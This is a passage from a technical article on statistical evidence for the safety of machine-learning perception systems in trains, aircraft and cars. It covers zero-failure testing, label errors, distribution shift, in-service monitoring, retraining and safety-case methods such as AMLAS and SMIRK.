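An assessor who is only 50% confident before testing that the target is met needs a longer test than the zero-failure rule requires. Prior confidence makes the test much shorter only if the assessor is already nearly convinced. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise notes that high prior confidence could make road testing of autonomous vehicles feasible.

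Zhao and colleagues want to derive this prior confidence from the development process, for example from formal verification that small changes to an image don't change the network's output. Such evidence is useful, but it doesn't show how often the network misses a faded sign in low sun, and nobody has a calibrated way to turn it into 90% confidence in a miss probability of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. If an assessor claims 90% when the evidence only supports 50%, the test will be about a quarter as long as it should be. Experience with an earlier version has a similar weakness, because even a small software change can alter how the detector behaves.

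The basic method also assumes that encounters are independent. Zhao and colleagues expected violating this assumption to have a negligible effect if failures are rare, though they called for further studies. But Salako (2022) later concluded, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, that ignoring even the slightest correlation could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

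*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if the assessor has some doubt that the tests are independent, more tests without failures first raise confidence that the target is met and eventually lower it. This is probably because a very long run of successes could also mean that the tests are so similar that they amount to one test repeated many times. Some failures among the successes make this explanation less plausible, so in the same analysis, confidence can approach 100% when there are failures. An assessor who uses the method should therefore include doubt about independence in the prior, and developers should make the encounters as different from each other as they can.

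### Looking for undetected types of obstacle

Gleirscher and colleagues consider it impractical to measure a very small miss probability by plain sampling. They cite an estimate that measuring a misclassification probability of $10^{-12}$ would take about $10^{13}$ images. They propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every kind of coupon at least once.

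Their "coupons" are classes of obstacle images. Two images belong to the same class if one could gradually change into the other without any change in the network's output. Developers draw images of obstacles at random from a large database until they have at least one from each class the network recognises. If class $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$, the expected number of draws for $\ell$ classes is

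$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(1 - e^{-p_i x}\right)\right) dx$$

For 20 equally common classes, this is about 72 images. Developers then suppose that the network never detects one further type of obstacle, which makes up a share $p_u$ of all obstacles. They add this type to the formula, calculate how many draws would very probably include it, and keep drawing until they reach that number. If no undetected obstacle appears, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

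The method still needs many images. If $p_u$ is one in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of drawing the hidden type at least once. This is the zero-failure rule, with $p_u$ in place of $p$. Because Gleirscher and colleagues also repeat the draws in many verification runs, their test can take even more images than plain sampling. The method is useful because it shows whether the test has covered the known classes.

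The freight-train design needs few test images per channel because each channel may miss up to 4% of obstacles. Detecting 74 independent obstacles without a miss shows with 95% confidence that a channel meets this limit. The claim for the whole system then depends on multiplying the miss probabilities of six channels.

The database matters more than the formula. If it contains no overturned trailers, no number of draws will reveal that the network can't detect them. If overturned trailers are rarer in the database than on the railway line, the test will give them too little weight.

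### Other ways to test less

Betschinske and colleagues review ten ways to shorten road tests and conclude that none of them can fully replace road testing. Those not yet discussed in detail save test data in the following ways:

| Method | Why it needs less data | What developers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring encounters and misses separately | They don't have to wait for rare objects to appear | The objects in the test are as hard to detect as those in service |
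| Testing redundant channels separately | Each channel has a looser target | The channels' misses are independent, or their correlation is known |
| Choosing difficult routes | Misses happen more often | They know where misses happen and how common such places are |
| Extreme value analysis | Near misses are more frequent than misses | Rare misses follow the same pattern as near misses |
| Replaying old recordings | New software doesn't need new journeys | Sensors, their mounting and traffic are still the same |
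| Simulation | Simulated encounters cost almost nothing | The detector responds to simulated images as it does to real ones |
| Testing selected scenarios | Uneventful driving drops out | The list of scenarios is complete, and results change smoothly between the tested cases |

Measuring the obstacle rate and the miss probability separately can save the most test time for obstacle detection. The freight train needs 30 million test hours mainly because it meets only two obstacles a day. Developers could instead count real obstacles in ordinary operation and measure the miss probability with staged ones. The error probabilities of the two measurements add up, so each needs 97.5% confidence for a total of 95%. For a miss probability of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, this takes about 3.1 million staged obstacles. At one a minute, the test would last 51,000 hours, which is almost 600 times shorter but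 still huge. The result would also apply only to obstacles like the staged ones.

Testing redundant channels separately reduces the amount of test data needed, but the reduction depends on how correlated their misses are. If the misses of two channels were independent, each channel could miss about one obstacle in 900 and the pair would still meet the freight train's target, so about 2,700 obstacles without a miss would be enough for each channel. If their misses had a correlation of 0.01, each channel would need about 25,000. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that even with a correlation this weak, testing the subsystems of an automated car separately reduces the number of frames needed by a factor of only about 100, to at least 15 billion.

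Testing on difficult routes finds misses quickly, but it reduces the amount of test data needed only if developers assume that the other conditions are safe. Suppose low sun occurs in 1% of encounters with Pai's signs and developers believe that the network misses signs only then. The network could miss 2% of the signs in low sun and still meet the target, and showing that it misses no more than this takes 150 encounters. If developers must also show that it rarely misses signs in the other 99% of encounters, and they split the target equally between the two conditions, they need about 370 encounters in low sun and 36,500 in other conditions.

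Extreme value analysis extrapolates from how close the system came to failing. For the sign detector, developers could record the distance at which it confirms each sign, fit a distribution to the shortest distances, and estimate how often a confirmation would come too late. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues used this approach to estimate collision rates from much less driving than a zero-failure test would take. The results agreed with traffic statistics, but the estimates were sensitive to how closeness to a collision was measured. The approach can also overlook signs that the detector never recognises. If a network confirms nearly all signs at 80 metres but always misses a certain faded sign, the recorded distances won't reveal the problem.

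A simulator can produce 15,000 approaches quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated signs. To apply it to real signs, developers would have to show that the miss probabilities for simulated and real signs agree, which would take thousands of real approaches if the detector misses one sign in 5,000. Betschinske and colleagues add that current models of sensors and surroundings aren't accurate enough to replace real driving, and that small inaccuracies can greatly change the results. Simulation is more useful for finding situations in which the detector fails, because a single convincing failure is informative however rare it is.

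### Errors in the reference labels

All of these calculations assume that developers recognise every miss. But developers usually rely on hand-drawn labels to identify misses, and annotators overlook objects too.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used datasets. Several annotators in turn marked every object they could find in each image, and at least 11 people then judged what each object was. Experts then checked 600 random images from each dataset (for the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, all 500 validation images) for objects that were still missing. The original labels had left out 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI. The new labels still left out 3.8% and 11.6%.

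The KITTI figure includes areas that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled, and many of the missing objects are tiny, so it should be treated with some caution. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that the annotators could classify with confidence, the missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. The estimates in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) also vary with the minimum size and how sure the annotators had to be, ranging from 42 to 683 pedestrians missing from the original labels in 1,497 KITTI images.

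Missing labels affect the two error rates differently. If the detector finds an unlabelled pedestrian, the evaluation counts a false alarm, so the measured false alarm rate is too high. If the detector also overlooks her, the evaluation counts nothing, and the measured miss rate is probably too low. Let $u$ be the share of objects without a label. The true miss rate is

$$\text{miss rate} = (1-u)\,m_{\text{labelled}} + u\,m_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

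Objects that people overlook when labelling tend to be hard for detectors too. If 2.4% of objects have no label, and the detector misses 1% of the labelled objects and half of the unlabelled ones, its true miss rate is 2.2%, more than twice the measured value.

Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed the detectors' measured performance but largely preserved their ranking. A stable ranking helps researchers compare detectors, but a safety case depends on absolute performance. At a target of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, even very accurate labels may not be accurate enough. Suppose the labels omit one sign in 1,000 and the network misses exactly those signs. The network can then pass a zero-failure test with 15,000 labelled signs, although it misses five times as many signs as the target allows.

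Labels for objects that aren't there cause the opposite problem. If one label in 10,000 marks a sign that doesn't exist, a perfect detector would fail the same test 78% of the time. If developers inspect only the apparent misses and delete the wrong labels, they remove the errors that count against the detector but not those that favour it. To avoid this bias, reviewers should also search a random sample of the recordings for unlabelled objects, without seeing the detector's output.

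Such a review can't prove that the labels are complete enough for the strictest targets. In the sample of 600 KITTI images, the 95% margin of error for the share of missing objects was about one percentage point, which is 50 times the target for missed signs. For rare encounters, a source other than the images gives a better reference. An airport survey gives the position of every sign, and people who stage an obstacle on a track know where they put it. A complete list of encounters from such a source also includes those that both the annotators and the detector missed.

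## Checking that the measured rates hold in use

Suppose Pai's system finds all 15,000 no-entry signs in a test, 15 of them in fog. This is enough to show that it meets its target of one missed sign in 5,000. The operator then moves the aircraft to airports where one sign in ten is in fog. By the zero-failure rule, the 15 foggy signs show only that the system misses no more than 18% of signs in fog. At the new airports, it could miss 1.8% of all signs, 90 times the target, without contradicting the test.

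### Why a bound depends on the mix of conditions

If $\pi_i$ is the share of encounters that take place in situation $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability of a missed encounter there, the overall miss probability is

$$q = \sum_i \pi_i\, q_i$$

Test data give a bound on this sum only for shares that match those in the test. Statisticians call a change in these shares between test and use a distribution shift.

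Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure how far a test set's mix is from the mix in service. One of their measures is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |\pi_i^{\text{test}} - \pi_i^{\text{service}}|$$

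At $D = 0.05$, the share of any group of situations differs by at most five percentage points. This difference could raise the system's miss probability by up to five percentage points if the system always fails in one of the situations. The mix in service is uncertain because developers have to estimate it from limited observations, so the method gives a range for $D$ instead of a single value.

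### A pedestrian detector in fog

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much a detector's recall in particular conditions can differ from its overall recall. They trained a YOLOv12 detector, a recent version of a widely used design, on the driving dataset BDD100K, then sorted its results on the validation images by weather and time of day. The intervals in the table are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals calculated from their counts.

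| Situation | Labelled persons | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% | 8–45% |

The interval for fog is wide, but all of it lies far below the overall recall. If the detector really found 65.3% of people in fog, it would find five or fewer out of 22 only about once in 18,000 tests. This assumes that the 22 outcomes are independent, although several of the people may be in the same image. Judging by these counts, recall in fog seems poor, and only its exact value is uncertain. Herd and colleagues, however, class this situation as one where recall seems adequate but needs more testing.

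They express their estimates in subjective logic, which separates what the data support from what is still unknown. If the detector found $r$ people and missed $s$, then

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. The estimated recall is the belief plus an assumed share of the uncertainty, here one half. For the people in fog, belief is 0.21, disbelief 0.71 and uncertainty 0.08, so the estimated recall is 25%. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives the same result. With little data, the estimate depends strongly on the assumed share. The test set contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, but the estimated recall is still 33%, all of which comes from the assumed share.

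The method then combines the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. For persons, the combined recall is again 65.3%, but the uncertainty is 0.0017, 21 times the 0.00008 from the pooled count. A pooled count of about 1,150 people, rather than the actual 24,650, would give the same uncertainty. The interval is 4.6 times as wide, at about ±2.8 percentage points instead of ±0.6.

Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident, which is true if the mix of situations changes. If the people are independent and the mix stays the same, the pooled interval is correct even though recall differs between situations. The 21-fold increase probably comes mainly from how finely they divided the data. With $n$ people, the pooled uncertainty is about $2/n$. Averaging over $K$ situations, each weighted by its share of the data, gives about $2K/n$, whether or not recall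 differs between them. The increase therefore doesn't show how far recall would fall in a foggier region.

### The same detector in a foggier place

Developers can estimate that fall by putting new shares into the weighted sum. The detector finds 65.4% of people in conditions other than fog at dawn or dusk. The table also includes an invented sign detector that misses one sign in 100 in such fog and one in 10,000 otherwise. The ranges in brackets use the exact interval for recall in this fog and keep recall in other conditions fixed.

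| Share of encounters in fog at dawn or dusk | Recall of the pedestrian detector | Miss probability of the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09%, as in BDD100K | 65.3% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 64.9% (64.8–65.2%) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 61.1% (59.6–63.4%) | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 30% | 52.6% (48.1–59.4%) | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |

When 10% of encounters are in fog, the pedestrian detector's misses rise by only an eighth, because it already misses a third of people in good weather. The sign detector's misses rise tenfold. Rare conditions matter more when the target is stricter.

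The pedestrian figures are recall per image and count every labelled person, however distant or hidden, so they are not probabilities of a missed encounter. The method has other limits too:

- The number of situations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 situations, and showing that Pai's target is met in each would take 15 million encounters.
- Old observations count as much as new ones, so a gradual decline can go unnoticed.
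- The sum leaves out any situation that nobody thought to list.
- Wrong weather labels can do a lot of damage. If 1% of the clear-day results end up under fog, the estimated recall in fog doubles to 51%. Herd and colleagues report that such errors don't lead to overconfident estimates, but by their own formula the uncertainty would fall from 0.08 to 0.03.

### Does a target met in clear weather hold in rain?

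In their lidar study, Patel and Jung tested whether a performance target met under one condition also holds under another. Their detector combines four PointPillars networks trained from different random starting points, and reports a car only if at least three of them detect it. It rejects a detection if the networks' boxes differ too much or their confidence is too low. The target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames, so it constrains precision but not misses.

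They chose a rejection threshold on recordings from one condition so that the detector met the target at 95% confidence. They then used the same threshold under another condition, switching between near and far cars, clear weather and rain, or the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. They classed the target as applicable in the new condition if the whole confidence interval for wrong detections lay within the limit, and as not applicable if the whole interval lay above it. Otherwise the result was undetermined.

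With frames treated as independent, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. Under a limit of 1%, one threshold chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five random splits of the data. Under a looser limit of 10%, some thresholds also failed when moved from near to far cars or from clear weather to rain. In one of the rain comparisons, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, rose slightly in the same comparison, from 0.844 to 0.856, so developers who checked only this measure would have missed the problem.

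The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit each rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. Every correct detection rejected is a real car that the vehicle would ignore, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects.

When they counted whole recordings instead of frames, however, only five of the 240 comparisons gave a definite answer, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit. For a 1% limit, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent recordings without a wrong detection, and testing it takes another 368. Only 24 of the 150 nuScenes validation recordings show daytime rain, so the failure in rain is not yet established and needs further testing. The rainy recordings also differ from the others in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause. The study covers only cars and one type of network. On nuScenes, that network had only half its usual training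 and found 40% of the labelled cars.

### A limit for each situation

If the system meets its tolerable miss probability in every situation, it also meets it for every mix of situations, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. This doesn't cover changes within a situation, such as thicker fog than in the test. Checking each situation separately also takes more testing, because each one needs its own 15,000 encounters for a target like Pai's.

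Developers can instead allow more misses in rare situations and limit how often those situations occur. The invented sign detector meets Pai's target as long as no more than 1% of signs are in fog. That limit becomes a claim in the safety case, and the airline can check it against weather records and flight plans without retesting the detector.

If the whole interval for recall in a situation is below the limit, developers have to improve the detector or keep it out of that situation. If the interval is wide and includes the limit, they need more test data.

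### Robustness requirements and operating limits

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a defined set of conditions to every performance requirement. A requirement such as "shall detect pedestrians" doesn't specify, for example, how dirty the lens may be. The researchers list things that degrade a camera image, such as a misaligned sensor, an ageing lens, scratches, low light or a curved windscreen, and give each a few levels, such as no, low or high obstruction. They then remove impossible combinations and arrange the rest in a grid. Each row defines conditions under which the detector must still find pedestrians from 50 metres away. The approach is called situation coverage because developers can check which rows they have covered.

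Their five grids, one for each group of causes, have 252 rows in total. This is manageable only if causes from different groups don't combine, but they can, as with a scratched lens in low light. Combining all five grids would give about 81 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave finding the most important rows to future work, and they report no tests.

For a safety case, the levels must also be measurable and the requirement must include a rate. For the sign detector, the requirement could be: "The system shall confirm at least 99.98% of signs at a visibility of 300 metres or more, with up to 5% of the lens covered by dirt." (The visibility and dirt ranges are invented.) Testing only with clean lenses would not show that the system meets this requirement.

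If the detector can't meet its limit in fog, the developer can exclude fog from the operational design domain. The system then has to recognise fog and hand over to the pilot or stop. If 10% of signs are in fog, the system must recognise the fog at 91% or more of them for the invented detector to meet Pai's target in the remaining operation. The safety case must therefore also cover the fog sensor and its miss rate.

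### Monitoring in service

In shadow mode, the detector runs in ordinary vehicles and the system records its outputs without using them to drive. Developers can measure the real mix of conditions, the encounter rate and the false alarms per hour before anyone depends on the detector. After approval, they can keep monitoring the same figures. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes safety performance indicators as a way to monitor whether the claims in a safety case are still valid. For a detector, these indicators should include the share of encounters in each situation as well as the number of misses.

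How quickly fleet monitoring can detect a problem depends on the target. A system that just meets Pai's target misses about 20 signs in 50,000 flights with two signs each. For that system, an alarm set at 29 or more misses would go off by chance in 3% of sets of 50,000 flights. If the miss rate doubled, the alarm would detect it about 97% of the time.

A fleet of 1,000 freight trains that just meets its target would miss one obstacle every two years, so even a doubled rate could go unnoticed for years. The separate channels are easier to monitor because they miss obstacles far more often. If each train runs 5,000 hours a year and meets two obstacles per 24 hours of operation, the fleet meets about 417,000 obstacles a year. A channel that misses 4% of them would miss about 46 a day. If the misses of a module's two channels were independent, both would miss the same obstacle about 670 times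 a year. The other modules usually report these obstacles, so the joint misses can be counted, and a higher count would show within months that the channels are not independent.

### Finding misses that nobody labelled

A detector's log doesn't record the objects it missed, so developers need another record of which objects were present. Airport surveys provide one for signs, but none exists for people and fallen trees.

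Later images can often reveal earlier misses. If the detector finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, a program can trace her back through the recording and check whether the detector should have found her sooner. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a similar approach for a safety monitor that either allows or blocks a planned manoeuvre. The vehicle logs every decision with its inputs, the software version and the driving conditions. Analysts then judge whether the decision was right from what happened next, without using the monitor's score. If the monitor intervened, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad also show that logs which record failures without separating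 misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

Other sensors can also reveal misses. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) counts a miss for a sensor when the other sensors report an object in its unobstructed view. However, because sensors miss many of the same objects, a miss rate estimated from disagreements alone would be much too low. In the counts by Cao and colleagues, the camera missed 37% of the objects that the lidar found, but 54% of all objects. A disagreement can also be a false alarm. In a test in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a poster made the camera and lidar results disagree.

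*LFA* (2026) and *TRIM* (2026) use a network's internal activity to predict whether it has missed something in the current image. They learn this from labelled images and flag the whole image, not the missed object. These warnings can help people choose which recordings to review, but they don't give a miss rate. Automatic labelling has a similar weakness because it can also miss objects. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), automatic labelling found some objects that human annotators had overlooked, but on BDD100K it left small and partly hidden objects in heavy traffic unlabelled.

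People therefore still have to check a random sample of recordings, including ones that no program has flagged. Developers can review more recordings from rare situations, as long as they weight each situation by how often it occurs in use when they calculate the overall rate.

### When retraining voids the evidence

A reliability claim based on testing holds only for the software version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes. A retrained network may miss objects that the old one found, and researchers call such new errors negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines their rate as

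$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{\text{cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

Suppose the old version of a detector misses 100 of 10,000 objects. The new one finds 60 of these but misses 40 others, so it misses 80 in total. Recall has improved, but if all 40 new misses are children at one level crossing, that crossing has become more dangerous. Developers should compare the versions object by object. They should do the same when they change the evaluation program. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), fixing a fault in such a program for a video model raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, so a check of overall accuracy would have passed both versions.

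Avoiding negative flips altogether is difficult. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) changed a few parameters of a seven-class car-image classifier to try to correct its errors. When they allowed no new errors on the training or test images, they could repair very few old ones, sometimes one or none. They also point out that nobody can rule out new errors on images the developers don't have. A detector must locate objects as well as classify them, so it has at least as many ways to go wrong.

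After retraining a detector, developers have to remeasure its miss probabilities, false alarm rates and correlations between channels. Encounter rates and the mix of conditions don't depend on the network, so those figures remain valid. Developers can also test the new detector on old recordings from the same camera set-up, except any they used in training. If they retrained it on misses recorded by the fleet, they therefore need new recordings to test it.

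Comparing two versions on the same recordings also reduces labelling. The new miss probability can't exceed the old one plus the negative flip rate, so reviewers only need to look at encounters where the two versions disagree. The number of encounters needed doesn't fall, however. If the old version's miss probability is at most $10^{-4}$, Pai's target leaves room for a negative flip rate of up to $10^{-4}$, and showing that the rate is no higher takes about 30,000 encounters without a negative flip.

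Evidence may carry over in part if only the operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an automated car that has driven through a winter without failures and now faces summer in the same city. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, with an additional input for the assessor's confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. At 90% confidence, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario counts for less. The 90% comes from weather and traffic data, which show fewer adverse scenarios in summer (9% instead of 14%). But such data can't show that the detector handles summer difficulties, such as glare or dense foliage, as well as it handles winter ones.

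The study leaves software changes to future work, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the same kind of inference to new versions of a vehicle. The assessor then needs grounds to believe the new version is no worse than the old one. Higher overall recall isn't enough, because the new version may still be worse in fog.

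## Writing and judging the safety argument

A safety case must combine the tolerable hazard rate, the test results and the conditions of use into an argument an outsider can check. Assessors usually weren't present when the developers chose the numbers, so the safety case must state where each number comes from and what would invalidate it.

### An argument from hazard rate to test result

Suppose a driverless train may fail to report an obstacle in time at most $10^{-7}$ times per hour. A short version of the argument could look like this (all figures are invented):

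| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim about the system | The train fails to report an obstacle in time at most $10^{-7}$ times per hour |
| Derivation | It meets at most one obstacle per 1,000 hours, so it may miss at most one in 10,000 |
| Evidence for the encounter rate | Track records show 80 obstacles in 100,000 operating hours |
| Evidence for the miss probability | The system confirmed all 36,900 obstacles in a test in time |
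| Assumptions | The test obstacles are independent and as hard to detect as those in service, the train never exceeds 100 km/h, and the software and score threshold stay the same |

The track records give an upper limit of one obstacle per 1,000 hours, and the test gives an upper limit of one miss in 10,000, each at 97.5% confidence. Together, these limits support the claim about the system at 95% confidence. Developers who treated the measured 0.8 obstacles per 1,000 hours as exact would allow one miss in 8,000, which is too many if the true obstacle rate is higher.

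Recall per image doesn't appear in the table. To use it as evidence, developers would have to add a row with data on how misses in successive images depend on each other.

Each assumption needs an owner who checks that it still holds. If the operator raises the speed limit from 100 to 120 km/h, the braking distance grows by 44%. Some obstacles that the system confirmed in time during the test would then count as misses, even though the detector hasn't changed.

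### Assume-guarantee contracts

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write the detector's part of the argument as a contract. If the inputs satisfy certain assumptions $A$, the model $M$ has to deliver a guarantee $G$ with at least a stated probability. In conditional-probability notation, the contract is

$$\Pr\big(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) > \text{contract performance}$$

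where $i$ is an input. A second formula connects the contract to the tests. If $E(s)$ is the result measured on a sample $s$ of inputs that satisfy the assumptions, then

$$E(s) > \text{measurement target} \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr\big(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) > \text{contract performance}$$

For the train, an input should be a complete approach to an obstacle. The assumptions could be a clean lens and at least 800 metres of visibility, the guarantee would be that the detector confirms the obstacle before the last braking point, and the contract performance would be 99.99%. If visibility drops to 300 metres, the contract no longer applies and another part of the system has to slow the train. The contract makes gaps easier to find because somebody else has to handle each of the detector's assumptions.

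Burton and colleagues mark six points where the argument needs further support:

1. The assumptions hold in operation.
2. The required performance is enough for the system to be safe.
3. The training process and the choice of model are suitable.
4. The training data are sufficient.
5. The test data are sufficient.
6. The results on the test data support the performance claim.

The derivation from a hazard rate belongs at the second point, which the detector's developers can't settle alone because it depends on encounter rates, brakes and other barriers. At the sixth point, Burton and colleagues ask for a demonstrable correlation between the measured quantity and the contract performance. This rules out many popular metrics, including average precision, which has no fixed relationship to missed encounters.

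Ordinary tests can't establish a claim as strong as the arrow in the second formula, so the contract needs a confidence level. The contract form also doesn't set the limits. In the pedestrian example, the permitted misses per frame are given only as the placeholder "FN%".

Their experiment shows why the fifth point needs more than a large test set. They hid the lower half of the detected pedestrians in 383 street images and looked at parts of the network that respond to legs. These parts were active for 80 to 85% of the pedestrians before the masking and for 5 to 25% afterwards. A count of misses would not have revealed this reliance on legs. If pedestrians whose legs are hidden by parked cars are rarer in the test set than on the road, the measured miss rate could be too low.

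### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such a safety case during development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages. The last column of the table adds the numbers that a detector's safety case needs at each stage.

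| Stage | What developers do | Numbers needed for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the component's role, its environment and the safety requirements allocated to it | Tolerable hazard rate, encounter rate |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into requirements for machine learning | Miss probability per encounter, recall per image, false alarms per hour |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect data for training, development tests and final verification | Share of each condition, independent encounters in each set |
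| 4. Learning | Train the model and check it on development tests | Score threshold |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on training | Misses, encounters, confidence bound |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the whole system | Missed encounters after the confirmation rule, false reactions per hour |

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument. Developers return to earlier stages when a test reveals a problem. The second stage explicitly requires a traceable link between the machine-learning requirements and the system's safety requirements, because developers have to demonstrate that the two are equivalent.

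However, AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements from an earlier hazard analysis, so the link can only be as quantitative as those requirements. If the only requirement is to "detect pedestrians", developers can complete all six stages without calculating a hazard rate.

### Pedestrian detection at crossings

Researchers at York and Bosch worked through the requirements for a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing in Britain by day. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start with the requirement that the car stop if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive three requirements for the detector:

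- At 50 metres from the crossing, it identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing.
- It misses an object in no more than one of five frames.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

Gauerhof and colleagues base the 50 metres on braking distance. They assume that comfortable braking slows a car by about 20 km/h per second, and conclude that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, it would stop in three seconds and 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds only if it didn't brake. The error is conservative, since it leaves 1.5 seconds for detection and reaction, but a safety case should state this margin explicitly. Otherwise, someone may later correct the braking distance and leave no time for detection and reaction.

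The one-in-five rule has a different justification. The computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and the next program in the chain ignores changes that last a single frame. This explains why one miss is harmless, but not how often two or more may occur. Taken literally, the rule allows no exceptions, and no finite test can show that there will be none.

The position requirement leads to a requirement for the labels. If a labelled box left out an arm, a detector could seem to be within 50 centimetres of the pedestrian when it wasn't. The labelled boxes therefore have to contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. This is a good example of traceability, although it concerns geometry rather than probability.

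The evidence fell far short of the requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of street videos, and measured a log-average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels high and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. This metric averages the miss rate over a range of false-alarm levels, so it doesn't give the miss rate at any single threshold. Most pedestrians in the videos were also much closer than 50 metres, and the researchers lacked the software to check the one-in-five rule. Writing down their safety requirements allowed them to conclude that the dataset was insufficient.

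### SMIRK and its requirements

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the system's machine-learning component, published along with the software and data. SMIRK operates on country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

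When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and rejects the detection if it doesn't. The anomaly detector is meant to keep the car from braking for cones and other objects that the network mistakes for people. If the detection also passes a final plausibility check, the car brakes.

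The table gives the main requirements and the results on the verification data, which contain about 209,000 images:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
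| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets all requirements, but it fails the last one as written. That requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image runs. The component had more than one miss in 2.3% of runs, which passes only because the test report uses a limit of 3%. The different limits may be a simple inconsistency and don't prove that anyone relaxed the limit after seeing the result. A reviewer could check the public version history of the project's documents.

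Within 80 metres, SMIRK's anomaly detector reduces false positives from 330 to 23 but raises misses from 210 to 2,972, which is nine additional misses for every false positive avoided. Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it also keeps treating it as one. The run requirement allows one miss in five images, but if the anomaly detector causes that miss by rejecting a pedestrian, SMIRK ignores the pedestrian for the rest of the encounter.

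Borg and colleagues calculate the 94.4% in the first row by dividing by all images, including 5,880 without a pedestrian. The figure is therefore not recall, and even a perfect detector would reach only 96.3%. Recall from the same counts is 98.0%, so in this case the unusual definition makes the system look worse.

For false positives, the definition makes the network look better. About half of the network's 330 false positives were pyramids. That is roughly 3% of the images without a pedestrian, but only 0.1% of all images, because 96% of the images within 80 metres show a pedestrian. On a real road, most objects that trigger the radar might not be pedestrians.

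### SMIRK's results by subgroup

Recall in the verification data differs between groups. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts of correct detections and misses, and they cover all distances unless stated otherwise.

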